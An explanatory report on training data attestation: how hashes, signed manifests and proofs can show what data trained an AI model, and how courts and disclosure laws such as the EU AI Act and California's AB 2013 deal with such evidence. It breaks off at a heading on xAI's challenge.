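# Training data attestation as evidence in AI regulation and litigation

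## What training data attestation is and who needs it

Training data attestation is the practice of stating which data went into an artificial intelligence (AI) model, in a form that someone else can check. The statement may come from the model's developer, a machine that ran part of the work, or an outside examiner. It can be an inclusion claim (for example, that the training data included a particular novel), an exclusion claim (that it included no hospital records), or a claim of completeness (that a list names all the data the developer used).

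Developers hold the training data and the records of it, which people with questions about the data usually don't have. Dozens of lawsuits over AI training were pending in the United States when the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) appeared. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require documentation from developers, but Aguirre and Millet objected in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that such documents still depend on the developer's word, which leaves many requirements "more declarative than really enforceable".

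### From source to model

A generative model, the kind that produces text or images, is a mathematical function with adjustable values. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with the function 2x + 5, which has the structure ax + b and the values 2 and 5. Changing the values to 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input. A modern model has billions of these values, called weights, which start out random. Training runs an example through the function, measures the prediction's error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over the dataset. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

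The path that data takes before and during training is easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each step. Most commercial developers publish far less.

Collection comes first. The Olmo team took most of its text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Other developers scrape sites themselves, buy licences, use their own users' data or, in some cases, download pirate libraries. A developer can easily record the address, date, method and terms of use when collecting the data, but may be unable to do so later because pages change and disappear. Records often become incomplete when developers reuse other people's datasets. The Olmo team's scientific papers in LaTeX format, for example, came from Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them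 from RedPajama, so anyone looking for a paper's terms of use has to trace it back through both collections. MIT Sloan, describing research into the origins of datasets, notes that practitioners combine and repackage collections without doing enough to attribute or document them.

The Olmo team filtered out spam and adult sites, very short and very long documents, repetitive text and pages not in English, which cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-identical pages, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a newspaper's article also appeared on other sites, the surviving copy may carry another site's address, in which case a search for the newspaper's domain would miss it.

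Developers also clean the documents they keep. They remove menus and "read more" links, and sometimes the name of the author or owner. The makers of the Pile, a widely used text collection, removed copyright information from medical abstracts this way. A developer could keep the filter code, its settings and a log of what it removed. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) identifies the steps from raw data to final training set as a part that existing pipelines cannot fully verify.

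Developers then convert the text into tokens, which are numbers assigned to words, parts of words and punctuation marks. They also choose how much of each source the model gets, a step called mixing. The Olmo team drew a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of just over 9 trillion, discarding the lowest-quality web text and repeating the best up to seven times. Only 3.15 billion web documents remained, just over 1% of the starting number. A page's presence in Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence that Olmo 3 trained on that copy, although the same words may have survived in a duplicate.

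The useful record is a list of the documents that training used, in order and with repeats. Even the Olmo team's published mixes are reconstructions of what its training runs sampled, though the team states that they contain every token used. The larger of its two base models stopped pretraining after 5.5 trillion tokens, short of the full mix, so a document's presence in the mix does not quite prove that the model trained on it.

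Pretraining is the long stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Olmo 3 then went through midtraining on 100 billion tokens, many of them synthetic, meaning written by software or another model. Some were question-and-answer "flashcards" made from Reddit, so a forum post could influence the weights without its original wording appearing in the midtraining data. Olmo 3 next trained on long documents and then went through post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour with curated examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and automatic rewards.

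Training can continue after a model is released. Meta published the weights of Llama 3, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own products. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that referring broadly to a model's "training" can obscure who used which data and for what purpose. An attestation can obscure the same facts if it identifies neither the training stage nor the checkpoint it covers.

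### Why opening the file does not answer the question

A model file holds the weights and some settings, but no index of sources where someone could look up a title. It is also too small to hold a complete archive of the sources. The 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model, at two bytes each, take up about 64 gigabytes, while the pool of web text behind it came to 36.5 terabytes, more than 500 times as much.

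Whether the weights hold copies of some works is a separate, disputed question. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers reflecting statistical relationships. News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, replied that models had produced near-identical text and that the effect is the same as retention. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, reconcile the two positions by observing that a learned pattern can be abstract or highly specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized text. Meta cited a study that put one model's memorization rate at about one percent. The Office answered that one percent may not be trivial, because that model's training set had more than 200 million documents.

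A long verbatim passage in a model's output is good evidence that some copy of the passage was in the training data. Models do not reproduce most of what they trained on, though, so the lack of such a passage does little to show that a work was excluded. Proving exclusion in particular requires records from outside the model.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most technical records rely on the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Capitalizing a single letter changes the whole hash. Under the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

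Suppose a company trains a small model on three files: a cookbook, some court opinions and a batch of emails. In March an engineer hashes each file, writes the names and hashes in a list called a manifest, and hashes the manifest. She then adds a digital signature, made with a secret key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact manifest.

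If the company publishes the manifest's hash, it has made a commitment, which is a value that fixes the dataset without revealing it. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that the company cannot later show that it matches different contents. A hash alone does not hide the contents well when outsiders can guess them, since they can hash the guess and compare, so practical schemes mix in a secret random number.

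In September the publisher of a travel guide sues. The company hands over its three files, the publisher's expert recomputes the hashes, and they match. The expert now knows that the files have not changed since March. She cannot tell from this whether the training run used them, or whether there was a fourth file in another folder. She also cannot settle the matter by hashing the publisher's copy of the guide and looking for that hash in the manifest. If the company used the guide, it probably converted and cleaned the text first, which would have changed the hash.

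### Three meanings of one word

Lawyers, engineers and cryptographers all use "attestation", and they do not mean the same thing by it.

To a lawyer, a training data attestation is a sworn statement in which an engineer or executive declares, under penalty for lying, what data the company collected and used. The other side can question that person, and the statement can cover matters that no device measures, such as why the company chose a source or what it believed about a licence. But the witness may not know the facts, may be mistaken or may lie. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) starts from the premise that developers can falsify what they report about their own data.

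To a software engineer, a training data attestation is a signed technical record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what the record for a training run should contain: dataset versions and hashes, the training scripts, the software environment, settings and random seeds, the type of hardware, start and end times, and the hash of the resulting model. The paper adds that developers rarely bind such claims cryptographically to the model they describe. Hardware can also take the measurements. The design in *PAL*M* (2026) covers the model's architecture, dataset, configuration and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as inputs, and the trained model as the output. A signature shows who vouched for a record and that the record has not changed since, but it will still verify if an engineer signs a manifest that omits a folder.

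To a cryptographer, training data attestation can mean a proof that an outsider can check without trusting the developer. Choi and colleagues called this goal proof of training data, which they defined as a protocol by which a developer convinces a checker that stated data produced stated weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a recent example. The system records each training step in a signed, append-only chain, re-runs a random selection of steps, and answers queries about whether a given sample was in the data. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at the largest size training took at most 1.19 times as long. The fast version still requires some trust, because it assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the disguised program that does the signing. The system also does not cover how the developer obtained the data.

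A contract or a court filing that promises "attested" training data should say which of these it means.

### What each party wants to know

A developer typically wants to satisfy a customer or an authority without handing over its data or weights. It may also have questions of its own, because developers build on datasets and models from third parties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model, for example, may be unable to document that model's training history.

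A rightsholder wants to know only whether the developer used a particular work, from which copy, and under what permission. A data subject, the person whom the data describes, wants to know much the same about their personal information and may also want proof that a later removal worked.

Regulators have to ask about the whole dataset. Choi and colleagues mention questions about the total quantity of data, material likely to teach dangerous skills such as writing cyber-exploits, and data meant to make a model safer. A developer's list of sources, however long, is of limited use to a regulator who cannot tell whether it is complete.

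Courts need only the fact that decides a claim, but they need it in a form that the opposing side can challenge. In the United States, they can also compel access to evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over evidence. Discovery may be a rightsholder's only way to get the training data itself, though it covers only what the developer kept.

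### The trouble with rebuilding

Anyone who doubts that a program came from its published source code can compile the code again and compare hashes. If the build process is reproducible, a match ties the output to its inputs without relying on the vendor's word. Some software provenance practices assume that this check is available. Aguirre and Millet argued that retraining cannot provide the same check for an AI model's bill of materials (an inventory of its components), because training costs too much and does not produce the same weights twice.

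Auditing a model by fully retraining it is expensive, even for Olmo 3, which is modest by commercial standards. Ettinger and colleagues report that training it took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Choi and colleagues write that a government that audited this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

The weights differ between runs because of rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can alter a sum. For example, adding 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ and then 1 gives 1, but adding −10²⁰ and 1 first loses the 1 to rounding, so adding 10²⁰ then gives 0. Thousands of processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and tiny differences grow over a long run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes post-training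 runs that did not match bit for bit even though they shared a base model, a random seed and a way of dividing the work among processors. The same work exactly reproduced the random starting weights of some small released models, so the differences arose during training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small can produce "meaningfully different models".

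Developers can now eliminate this hardware noise, which Choi and colleagues could still call irreducible in 2023. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose every training operation anyone can repeat exactly, even on consumer hardware. It provides the full dataset and a checkpoint every 100 steps, but the model's core matrix calculations run several times slower than usual. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reasonably concludes that the obstacles to exact reproduction are now engineering tradeoffs rather than fundamental limits.

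That helps with future models more than with those already in dispute, because a developer that trained without deterministic settings cannot add them afterwards. A new training run with those settings would produce different weights from the original. An outsider also still needs the data, which few commercial developers will publish, and enough computing power to use it.

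## Deciding which fact about the data has to be proved

A dispute about training data can depend on at least eight facts, and evidence that proves one may be useless for another. Suppose a novelist suspects a developer of using her book. She may have to prove that the text was in the training data (inclusion), that the developer took its copy from a pirate site (acquisition), or that no licence covered the use. She may also have to prove that the copying took place in the country whose law she relies on, that the book was used to train the model now on sale rather than an abandoned experiment, or that the company's staff knew the source was illegal. The developer may reply that none of its released models was trained on the book (exclusion). It can support that claim only with records that leave nothing out (completeness).

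A download log can prove that a developer acquired a file, even if nobody trained on it. A long verbatim passage in a model's output is evidence that the text was in the training data, but it does not show where the developer got the text or whether it paid. In the best-known copyright rulings of 2025, the developers mostly accepted that they had trained on the works, and the parties disputed other issues.

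### How the developer got its copies

In Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by authors against the developer of the Claude models, how the company acquired books mattered more than its training on them. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic acquired and used the books. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirate collection of 196,640 books. That June he copied at least five million more files from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 it began instead to buy millions of print books, and its contractors cut out and scanned the pages. Engineers chose subsets of both the pirated and the purchased books for training.

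Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission. He also allowed the scans, because each replaced a print copy that Anthropic had bought. He did not excuse the pirated copies that the company kept in a permanent, general-purpose library. Anthropic held both pirated and purchased copies of at least two books by each author, so one copy of a text could be lawful while another was unlawful. The court could not have distinguished them by testing a finished model.

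What Anthropic did with the files afterwards also mattered. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Alsup called piracy of otherwise available books "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses them for a permitted purpose and then discards them. But he did not rest the decision on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them again. A developer that claims it downloaded files only for training therefore needs deletion records as well as training records.

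### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Because the claim was about downloading, the authors' lawyers could prove it from Anthropic's files without examining the models. Anthropic handed over about 7 million files from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with the catalogues of titles, authors and other metadata that it had downloaded with them. The court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* describes how the lawyers and their experts used these to compile a list of works. They extracted ISBNs (standard numbers that identify editions of books) from the text of the files, and also used metadata entered by the pirate libraries' users. They then compared the results with U.S. Copyright Office records and industry ISBN databases, checking many entries by hand.

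The court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) gives a detailed example, Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse*. Anthropic's LibGen download contained two copies, which counted as one work. The Copyright Office had registered the book in 2013, the year it came out, with Graeber as the author. In a 2007 contract, he had given a publisher the exclusive right to reproduce it in English in return for royalties, which left him a "beneficial owner" under US law. The proof for this one book therefore took a downloaded file, a registration certificate and a contract.

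Alsup's order also describes a way to match books by hash when the files are not identical. Software can extract the text from each file, standardize the formatting, cut the text into many pieces and hash each piece separately. A small edit then prevents one piece from matching, but the rest still match. Both sides used such methods to find the named authors' books.

Most of the files were left off the list. About 3 million were duplicates. Of the roughly 4 million different works that remained, around 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and most of those had no US registration. Many of the English works were also unregistered or had been registered too late. Other files were empty, corrupted or incomplete. The final list has 482,460 works, about one for every 15 files, and each work has its own copyright registration number.

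Alsup refused to certify a class for the Books3 collection because its metadata was poor. MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025) quotes him as saying that identifying its titles and authors "would be too problematic". The court accepted that Anthropic had downloaded *To Be A Friend Is Fatal* by Kirk Wallace Johnson, one of the authors who brought the case, but the class did not cover that book because the pirated copy came from Books3.

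The parties agreed on some facts instead of proving them. To qualify, a book needed a registration that predated Anthropic's download or came within three months of publication. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets 10 August 2022 as the download date for every work, although the LibGen downloads had ended by July 2021. A book that its publisher registered in January 2022 could therefore qualify even if Anthropic had copied it the previous summer. The parties also stipulated, for the settlement only, that every listed work met the criteria, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights. An expert in another case should not treat the list as a court's finding on when Anthropic downloaded a given book.

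The version of a dataset matters as much as its name. Some authors found their books in *The Atlantic*'s searchable list of LibGen and wanted to know why the Anthropic settlement left them out. The magazine had used a 2025 copy of LibGen's metadata, so its list includes books added after July 2021, which Anthropic could not have obtained in its earlier LibGen download.

The court dealt with completeness by defining the class to include only works on the list. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) confirms this and that owners of works missing from the list receive no payment but keep their claims. This worked well for deciding who had given up which claims, but it makes the list a record of the settlement's scope and a very incomplete record of what Anthropic downloaded.

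The settlement pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because they were excluded from the legal fees.

### Which model used which data

An author whose book is on the list has good evidence that Anthropic downloaded it, but much weaker evidence that Claude trained on it. In the settlement, Anthropic made an exclusion claim, representing that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any large language model it had released commercially. In the fair-use order, Alsup wrote that the company had used parts of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi to train different models. Both statements can be true if the models trained on LibGen and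 PiLiMi were never released commercially. Anthropic's statement does not mention Books3 or cover unreleased models.

The court repeated the statement as Anthropic's own representation and made no finding on whether it was true. Checking it would require a complete record of the data behind every released model. Anthropic had at least part of such a record, a spreadsheet showing the mix of data it had used for various models. It gave the spreadsheet to the authors during discovery, then clawed it back in April 2025. The parties were still disputing it when Alsup ruled on fair use. He observed that Anthropic could have offered the evidence itself and held the gaps in the record against the company, because a defendant who relies on fair use has to prove it.

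If the authors had had the burden of proof on that point, the missing spreadsheet would have hurt them. The burden often determines which side a poor record hurts, so some proposals would shift it by law.

### What the developer knew

US copyright law lets an owner claim between $200 and $150,000 in damages for each work. For the 482,460 listed works, the total could in theory be anywhere from $96 million to $72 billion. Much of the difference depends on Anthropic's state of mind. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), to win the larger sums at trial, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that Anthropic copied wilfully. Anthropic could have tried to reduce the damages by proving that it reasonably believed its copying was fair.

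The evidence on this came from internal messages and testimony. A signed manifest would have recorded the files, but not what people at the company knew or said about them. Alsup found that the co-founder knew the Books3 and LibGen copies were pirated. The chief executive had written of wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and the company later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". When the PiLiMi files became available, an employee replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate site that PiLiMi had copied.

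### Downloading and sharing in Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's fair-use ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court reached a different view of pirate downloads. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models, and Meta did not dispute that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and trained on them. Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use without a trial. He stressed that the decision covered only these authors, who in his view had made the wrong arguments. He thought that large numbers of machine-written books could well harm the market for human ones, and that this would often make such training unlawful. But the authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm to their own books. Even a perfect attestation of Meta's training data would not have helped them on this point, because they needed evidence about sales.

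Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a use separate from training. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training, so the fair-use ruling covered them as well. The plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal this point early to the Ninth Circuit. Chhabria refused in July 2026, according to Copyhype (2026), so the disagreement between the two judges remained unresolved for now. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a federal judge in New York is also considering fair use in the litigation against OpenAI.

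Chhabria's ruling did not resolve a separate claim that Meta had distributed the books. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer normally sends pieces of a file to other users while it is still receiving the rest. If Meta's machines did this, the company may have distributed copies as well as downloading them. The proof would come from the software's settings, its logs and records of network traffic, and what Llama learned from the books is irrelevant to this claim.

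### Where training took place

The training claim in Getty Images v. Stability AI depended on where the training happened. Getty, a picture agency, sued in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted that at least some images from Getty's websites were in the training data but maintained that the training had happened outside the United Kingdom. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, so a claim about training needs proof that the copying happened there.

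In 2023 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith let the training claim go to trial because some of the evidence conflicted with Stability's account of where the training took place. But Getty could not find proof of training in the UK, and dropped the claim during the trial in 2025. The best evidence of where a model was trained is a cloud provider's record of which data centre ran each job. Staff addresses are much weaker evidence, since an engineer in London can start a training run in Virginia.

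Getty's remaining copyright argument concerned the finished model. UK law restricts importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were one. In November 2025 Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an article under that law, but ruled that these weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over imitations of its watermarks in the output of early versions. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

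### Lyrics as evidence of what the model holds

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court decided that a different model did contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in its training data. ChatGPT produced them largely word for word in response to simple requests.

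The Munich judges compared the outputs with the lyrics and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They found that the models had memorized the lyrics, and that a memorized text in the weights is a reproduction under copyright law. The court held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, because it allows copies made to analyse data but does not allow a model to retain the works. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the requests, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

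OpenAI had already accepted that the lyrics were in the training data, but their reproduction also showed that they could still be recovered from the model. The London judge had considered whether an image model was a copy of its training pictures without evidence comparable to these nine nearly complete texts. In Bartz, Alsup had avoided the question by assuming that the models held compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books and finding fair use anyway. A ruling on whether one model's weights contain copies is poor evidence about another model, or even about other works in the same model.

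The Munich court also refused to infer a licence, reasoning that rightsholders do not have to expect their work to be used for training, so their silence did not amount to consent. A developer that relies on permission should be able to produce the contract, or the website terms that applied on the day it collected the data. Sometimes proof of purchase is enough. Anthropic had no licence from the authors to scan their books, but it could show that it had bought the copies.

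The finding that a developer had trained on the works did not depend on a statistical test of the model in any of these four cases. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the fair-use decision in Bartz relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. They expect future defendants to admit less, which seems right given what the admissions cost Anthropic. Technical work did matter in Bartz, but the experts did it on files the company had kept. The Munich case came closest to relying on a model's behaviour, and published extraction studies offer similar comparisons between model output and other works.

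### When the claim concerns people

Privacy claims often depend on whether people consented to the use of their data and on which models were developed with it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had used faces from its users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

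In such a case, besides proving that a certain face was in the dataset, the FTC would have needed to know what the app had told each user, which setting the user had chosen and when the account closed. Complying with the deletion order, or checking that a company has complied, also requires a record linking each dataset to every model that used it.

In discrimination cases, the claimant may not have to prove anything about training data at first. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in California, alleging that its applicant-screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, partly because of biased training data. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in 2024 and, in 2025, gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join the age claim. The main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group disproportionately, even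 unintentionally, so the claim depends on who the tools rejected. The training data could help explain a disparity or identify a remedy, but a balanced dataset would not be a complete defence if the tools still screened out older applicants at a higher rate.

### Matching claims to records

The burdens below are the usual starting points under the law that applied in each example. They can shift during a case.

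| Claim | Fact it turns on | Who bears the burden | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copied a book from a pirate library (Bartz) | Acquisition: which file, from where and when | Rightsholder | The downloaded files, their metadata and dated download logs |
| The developer shared pirated books with others (Kadrey) | Whether its computers uploaded any part of them | Rightsholder | BitTorrent settings and logs, network traffic records |
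| Copying for training was fair use (Bartz, Kadrey) | What each copy was for, and harm to the market | Developer, though the rightsholder needs evidence of harm to answer a well-supported defence | Data mixes for each model, retention records, sales and licensing figures |
| The copying was wilful (Bartz) | What staff knew about the source | Rightsholder; the developer if it claims a reasonable belief that its use was fair | Internal messages, approvals and testimony |
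| No released model used a given source (Anthropic's statement in Bartz) | Exclusion, which depends on completeness | Whoever relies on the statement | A complete list of training data for every released model |
| Training infringed UK copyright (Getty) | Where the copying took place | Rightsholder | Cloud provider's records of where each job ran |
| The model itself contains a copy (GEMA, Getty) | Whether the work is recoverable from the weights | Rightsholder | Saved prompts and outputs, compared with the work and the training data |
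| The rightsholder gave permission (GEMA) | What the licence covered, and when | Usually the developer | Signed contract, or the terms in force on the collection date |
| A company misused personal photos (Everalbum) | Consent, and which models used the photos | Regulator | Consent and deletion logs linked to datasets and models |
| A hiring tool discriminates (Workday) | Unequal results, and whether the employer can justify them | Applicant for the results, employer for the justification | Outcomes by group, validation studies and the make-up of the training data |

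## What laws make developers disclose about training data

The law makes developers publish only a small part of the records that would settle these claims. The two main disclosure laws in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require a summary of the training data but not a list of individual works. A novelist who reads such a summary may learn that a developer used a dataset or website that could have contained her book, but she will rarely be able to confirm that her book was in it.

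### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This applies to free and open-source models too. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which also gives guidance. The summary must cover all stages of training and all data, whether or not copyright protects it. It does not have to cover documents that a finished model looks up to answer a question, unless the model also learns from them.

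The provider first names itself and the model version, gives the date the model went on the EU market, and ticks a size range for each type of data. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the middle range, as would a mix of about 1.2 billion tokens.

The provider then describes its sources under six headings, which vary considerably in the detail they require. The first covers public datasets. The provider must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used for training, measured after filtering. Smaller ones need only a general description. Books3, the pirate collection in the Anthropic case, held about 100 gigabytes of text. It would make up about 0.3% of a pool of public text the size of Olmo 3's 36.5 terabytes, so a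 provider could leave it unnamed.

A provider that scraped web pages itself must name its crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), explain what they were for and give the dates of collection. It must also describe how they behaved, for example whether they respected paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may not take. Finally, it must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped two million domains would list 200,000, while a start-up that scraped the same sites would list 1,000. The list will probably include national newspapers but not an illustrator's personal website. It gives only domain names, such as example.com, and doesn't identify the pages or works taken from them.

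The domain list also leaves out websites whose pages the provider got from someone else's dataset. The form treats snapshots of Common Crawl as public datasets, so a provider that took all its web text from them could name the snapshots and list no domains. A website's owner can search Common Crawl's index for the site, but a match is only weak evidence that the provider trained on it.

The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on a domain that is missing from the list. An answer would help the illustrator more than the list does, but providers don't have to give one.

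Providers can describe their remaining sources in more general terms. A provider with licensing deals has to state only that it has them and which types of data they cover, the rationale being that the rightsholders already know. It has to name private datasets from other suppliers only if their use is publicly known. It must disclose whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and name any model on the market that it used to generate synthetic data. Books that a company bought and scanned, as Anthropic did, would fall under the form's "other sources" category, which requires a short narrative description. The provider does not have to reveal the exact mix of its training data. The last part of the form covers the measures the provider took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

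A provider must publish the summary by the time a new model goes on the EU market. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. The provider may omit information about these older models if it cannot find it despite its best efforts, or if finding it would take disproportionate work, but it must state and justify each gap. Many of the current lawsuits concern models from before August 2025, so their summaries may be late and incomplete. Providers that train a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as a provider reports only the data it added.

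### What the AI Office checks

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could engage with providers only informally until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine providers up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the summary is among the duties the Commission now enforces. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay this enforcement.

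The Office may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but according to the Commission's notice, it will not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" or check whether a provider trained on specific content. The Office could act against a provider that leaves a domain in its top 10% off the form, but a dispute over whether a model trained on a particular article would go to mediation or the courts.

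The AI Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation that covers where the training data came from and how they obtained, selected and cleaned it. The Office can request this documentation and compare it with the public summary, but rightsholders have no general right to see it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to make sure that the documentation, the copyright policy and the summary are consistent. It warns that an inaccurate answer to a request may itself trigger enforcement. Publishing a false summary therefore carries a further risk, because the provider may later have to repeat the falsehood to a regulator or contradict it.

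The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as safety. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm represents providers before the Office. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. An engineer who knows that a summary omits a dataset can now report it confidentially. Such reports may catch more false summaries than reviewing the forms would.

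Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft EU procedural rules from October 2026, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the AI Office can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A provider that deletes its training records after five years could then be unable to defend its summary.

### California's twelve items

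California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, free or paid, if the system came out in 2022 or later. It exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but not small companies or open models. Before releasing a system or a substantial update, the developer must post documentation on its own website, including a "high-level summary" of the training datasets. *Civil Code section 3111* lists the twelve items the summary must address. The table below groups them by subject and compares them with the European form.

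| Subject | EU form | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and top scraped domains; general descriptions of most others | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Purpose | Purpose of each crawler | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose |
| Amount | One of three ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, in ranges or estimates if necessary |
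| Kind of data | Types of content and languages | Types of data points |
| Intellectual property | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs | Whether the datasets include protected material or are entirely in the public domain |
| Licences | Whether the provider has licensing deals, and for which types of data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| People's data | Whether it used data from users, and from which products | Whether the datasets include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
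| Processing | Measures to remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |
| Dates | Latest date of collection; period of any crawl | Period of collection; when development first used the data |
| Synthetic data | Names or descriptions of the models that produced it | Whether development used it |

Some of the disclosures California requires are of little use. Almost any developer that trains on web pages will have to say that its data include copyrighted material, so the answer doesn't distinguish one developer from another. The date a developer first used a dataset in development is more helpful, because it can show which models were built too early to have learned from it.

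The item on sources could be the most useful, but the law doesn't define how specific the answer must be. An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset, with sample values, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires a summary of the datasets together, and it is unclear whether "publicly available internet data" is a sufficient answer. Both xAI and OpenAI have answered in similarly broad categories.

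Developers can post the summary without anyone's approval, and AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce AB 2013 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures. But a state lawyer who reads only the summary can tell that a required item is missing more easily than that a statement is false. To show that a developer left out a source, the state would need the developer's internal records or a witness.

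### xAI's challenge

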